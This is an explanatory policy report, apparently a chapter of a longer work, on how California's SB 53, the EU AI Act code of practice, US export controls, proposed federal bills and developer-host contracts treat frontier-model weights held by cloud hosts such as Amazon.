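Companies chose or negotiated most of the safeguards around hosted models, from Amazon's ban on engineers' logins to Apple's ledger of servers. Governments have required much less. California and the European Union require the largest developers to protect their weights, but as of December 2026 neither has written a rule for cloud companies that hold someone else's weights. For 22 months, the United States had a licensing rule for exporting closed weights, but did not enforce it.

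### California's SB 53

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, includes its text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The act's main duties apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer secures "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

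SB 53 sets no minimum level of security. Each developer chooses its own practices, and the state can seek a civil penalty if the developer doesn't follow them or makes a "materially false or misleading statement" about following them. An accusation like Habryka's, that Anthropic was breaking its own security promise, could therefore now have legal consequences.

The act defines a developer as a company that trains a model, so a host has no duties under it for weights it only runs. Amazon or Google may count as developers because of the models they train, but the framework each would have to write covers those models, not Claude.

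The act does not define "unreleased", which could mean "unpublished" or "not yet on sale". Claude's weights fit only the first meaning, because Anthropic has never published them but customers have been able to buy access to the model for years. "Unpublished" makes more sense, because a theft does as much harm after launch as before. Under the other meaning, a developer could stop describing its security on the day the model reached Amazon Bedrock, just as more companies began to hold copies.

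California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. A theft of weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a technician at a cloud host sold a copy to a competitor and nobody was hurt, the developer would probably not have to report it.

In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group ARI preferred New York's RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed required reasonable cybersecurity protections, which would let the state act against a company whose own rules were too weak.

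### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed duties over weights. Signing the code is optional, and developers may show that they comply with the EU AI Act in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed, but Meta did not (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*,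 2026).

Signatories promise "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection for their models and their physical infrastructure". The promise lasts until the developer publishes the weights for download or securely deletes them, so it covers closed models already on sale. A model is exempt if a more capable model's weights are public.

An appendix lists the measures. Developers must keep "a secure internal registry of all devices and locations where model parameters are stored". They must encrypt weights in storage and in transit, decrypt them only into temporary memory, restrict entry to data centres, and check the backgrounds of employees and contractors who might get access. They must also use confidential computing "as appropriate", which allows for chips that don't support it. A developer that doesn't follow a listed measure must achieve the same objective another way.

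These duties cover copies held by a host, but the developer remains responsible for meeting them. Anthropic's registry would have to include the copies in Amazon's Bedrock accounts, which Anthropic cannot enter, so Anthropic needs Amazon to tell it where they are. Amazon also signed the code, but its signature covers "their models", which most naturally means the ones Amazon develops. The EU's NIS2 directive requires cloud companies to manage security risks and report significant incidents, but it is a general cybersecurity law and does not single out model weights.

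Each developer also names the attackers it intends to stop. The list must include outside groups of about ten professionals with up to €1 million and several months, which is close to the third level of RAND's scale. It must also include insiders, whom the code defines by their access to sensitive resources, not their employer. A technician at a cloud host fits that definition more easily than Anthropic's old phrase "internal employees". A host company that turned against the developer is as hard to place in these two categories as on RAND's scale. The developer must also plan for "other expected threat actors", so it has to decide whether it expects its own host to be one.

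Developers must describe these choices to the AI Office in a report, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The office can therefore see details that companies leave out of their public reports. On 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information, some of them about how developers protect their models against physical, human and AI-related risks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). The Commission has not named the recipients.

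### The American rule on exporting weights

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Besides tightening controls on advanced chips, the rule required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. It also covered weights produced abroad using chips made with American technology. It did not cover open-weight models or models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm King & Spalding.

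A developer would have needed permission to send such weights to a host abroad, as would a host moving its own copy to another country. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* described an exception for companies headquartered in allied countries. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) advised that cloud companies renting out computers for training were also expected to ask whether the customer planned to export the finished model.

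The rule also let approved data-centre operators, called validated end users, receive advanced chips under security conditions, some of which would not apply until January 2026. These provisions never had any practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it later, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

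The replacement took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally repeals the 2025 rule, including the control on weights, and focuses on access to computing power, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that gives Chinese companies remote use of more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, which rate about 15,800 each. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates also need licences, with some exceptions.

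The new rule does not itself control weights, but it affects where a developer can run a closed model. According to its preamble, the threshold can include computing rented to a non-Chinese customer that supplies AI models to a Chinese company. A developer that served Chinese firms from rented machines in Malaysia could therefore create a licensing problem for the host and the chip supplier. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that chips already installed can require authorisation if their use changes. Suppliers must also keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers.

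BIS may be exceeding its powers. It previously advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS had urged Congress to pass a law on remote access, apparently because the agency thought it needed one.

### When using a model counts as exporting it

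The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026 went further than the 2025 rule, which covered the weight file. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to obtain a licence before any export of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. His letter also treated a foreigner's use of the model through an API as an export, even without a transfer of the file.

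The letter relied on a 2018 law on emerging technologies and on rules against supplying foreign military intelligence. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), by lawyers at Mayer Brown, calls both uses novel. BIS had said in three opinions, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

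Lutnick withdrew the requirement after 18 days. In return, Anthropic agreed to address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing future models, and report malicious activity, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. The government never had to publish a general rule or show that its reading of the law was right, and other developers cannot be sure they won't receive a similar letter.

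| Measure | Whom it binds | Weights held by another company | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers | No separate provision | In force |
| EU code of practice | Developers that signed | Developer must account for every copy | In force |
| US rule of January 2025 | Anyone exporting closed weights | Licence needed, with exceptions | Repealed, never enforced |
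| US letter of June 2026 | Anthropic | Licence needed for any foreign recipient | Withdrawn |
| US rule of November 2026 | Chip suppliers and data-centre operators | No provision on weights | In force |

### Reaching weights through a host

A government can also go directly to the company that holds a copy and use ordinary legal means to get it. It can obtain a court order, seize servers, or compel local staff to use their access. No government is publicly known to have obtained a frontier model's weights this way.

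Two governments can have power over the same copy of a model's weights. If Amazon keeps a copy of Claude in Stockholm, Swedish authorities can act against the data centre because it is in Sweden, and American authorities can act against Amazon because it is an American company. The CLOUD Act concerns customers' data, but this copy is in Amazon's own accounts, so investigators could probably use an ordinary order for the company's records.

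Cloud companies sell "sovereign" services to customers who worry about such orders. These services usually keep data in one country or region, employ local residents to run the machines, and let customers hold their own encryption keys. Some also operate through a separate local company. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, in the German state of Brandenburg, runs separately from its other cloud regions. But a local subsidiary still has an American parent. In June 2025 Microsoft France's legal director told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without France's agreement, though he said it had not happened.

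Sovereign clouds are meant to protect the customer's data from a foreign state. They do less for a developer's weights, and may make them harder to protect. An American developer that sends a model to a sovereign cloud in Europe places a copy under European jurisdiction, where the US government can't easily vet the staff who look after it.

The developer could guard against that by encrypting the weights and keeping the key in its own country, but its government could then order it to withhold the key, cutting off the European customer. Amazon similarly cut off Fable 5 in every Region in June because of a US government order. A customer that wants a model no foreign government can switch off needs weights it can run by itself, such as those of a published model or a copy licensed from a developer like Mistral.

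### What Congress is considering

None of the main federal bills on frontier AI had become law by early December 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced one of them, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would require developers of frontier models to publish plans for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside review, according to Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The plans would have to cover the security of weights, according to amuse, *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter that criticises the bill.

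The bill would require annual audits of whether large developers followed their plans. Licensed organisations would also judge whether the very largest developers' plans were good enough, which nobody does under SB 53. According to Trahan's office, the bill as introduced would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. A revised version would leave stronger state laws in place.

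The proposals differ in whether officials would receive the weights. A 2025 Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers give the Energy Department their weights, code and training data on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department could then test a model independently, but it would have to protect its copy. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would instead put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could examine a model without taking a copy, much as OpenAI's outside assessors do. Evaluators stationed at Anthropic would learn little about how Amazon protects its copy of the weights unless they could also visit Amazon.

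Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, drawing on a Politico report, describes outside evaluators who would register with the Commerce Department and report imminent catastrophic risks within 72 hours. Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other agency could suspend it. If this had been law in June, Lutnick would probably have needed to persuade a judge before Fable 5 went offline, although a court might treat an export licence differently from a suspension.

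### What contracts have to settle

Developers and hosts have to settle the rest by contract, most urgently how the host will notify the developer of a theft. California's 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers an incident, but the host may be the only company able to discover it. SB 53 does not oblige the host to tell the developer, and most American breach-notification laws concern personal data. The contract therefore needs to set a deadline for the host to report a theft and give the developer the right to inspect the host's logs.

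A developer that signed the European code also needs terms with its host that let it keep its promises to the regulator. Those terms would require the host to report the location of every copy, check the backgrounds of people with access, and say which chips lack confidential computing. The code stops applying to a copy once it is securely deleted, but it sets no deadline for the host to delete it. The developer has to negotiate one, along with any ban on studying the weights or training other models on the model's outputs.

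Contracts can also prepare for government orders. A host can promise to challenge an order for the weights and to warn the developer when the law allows it, but it cannot promise to disobey. Customers need terms too, because none of these laws entitles them to a refund, a replacement model or a month's warning if a foreign government makes their supplier switch the model off.
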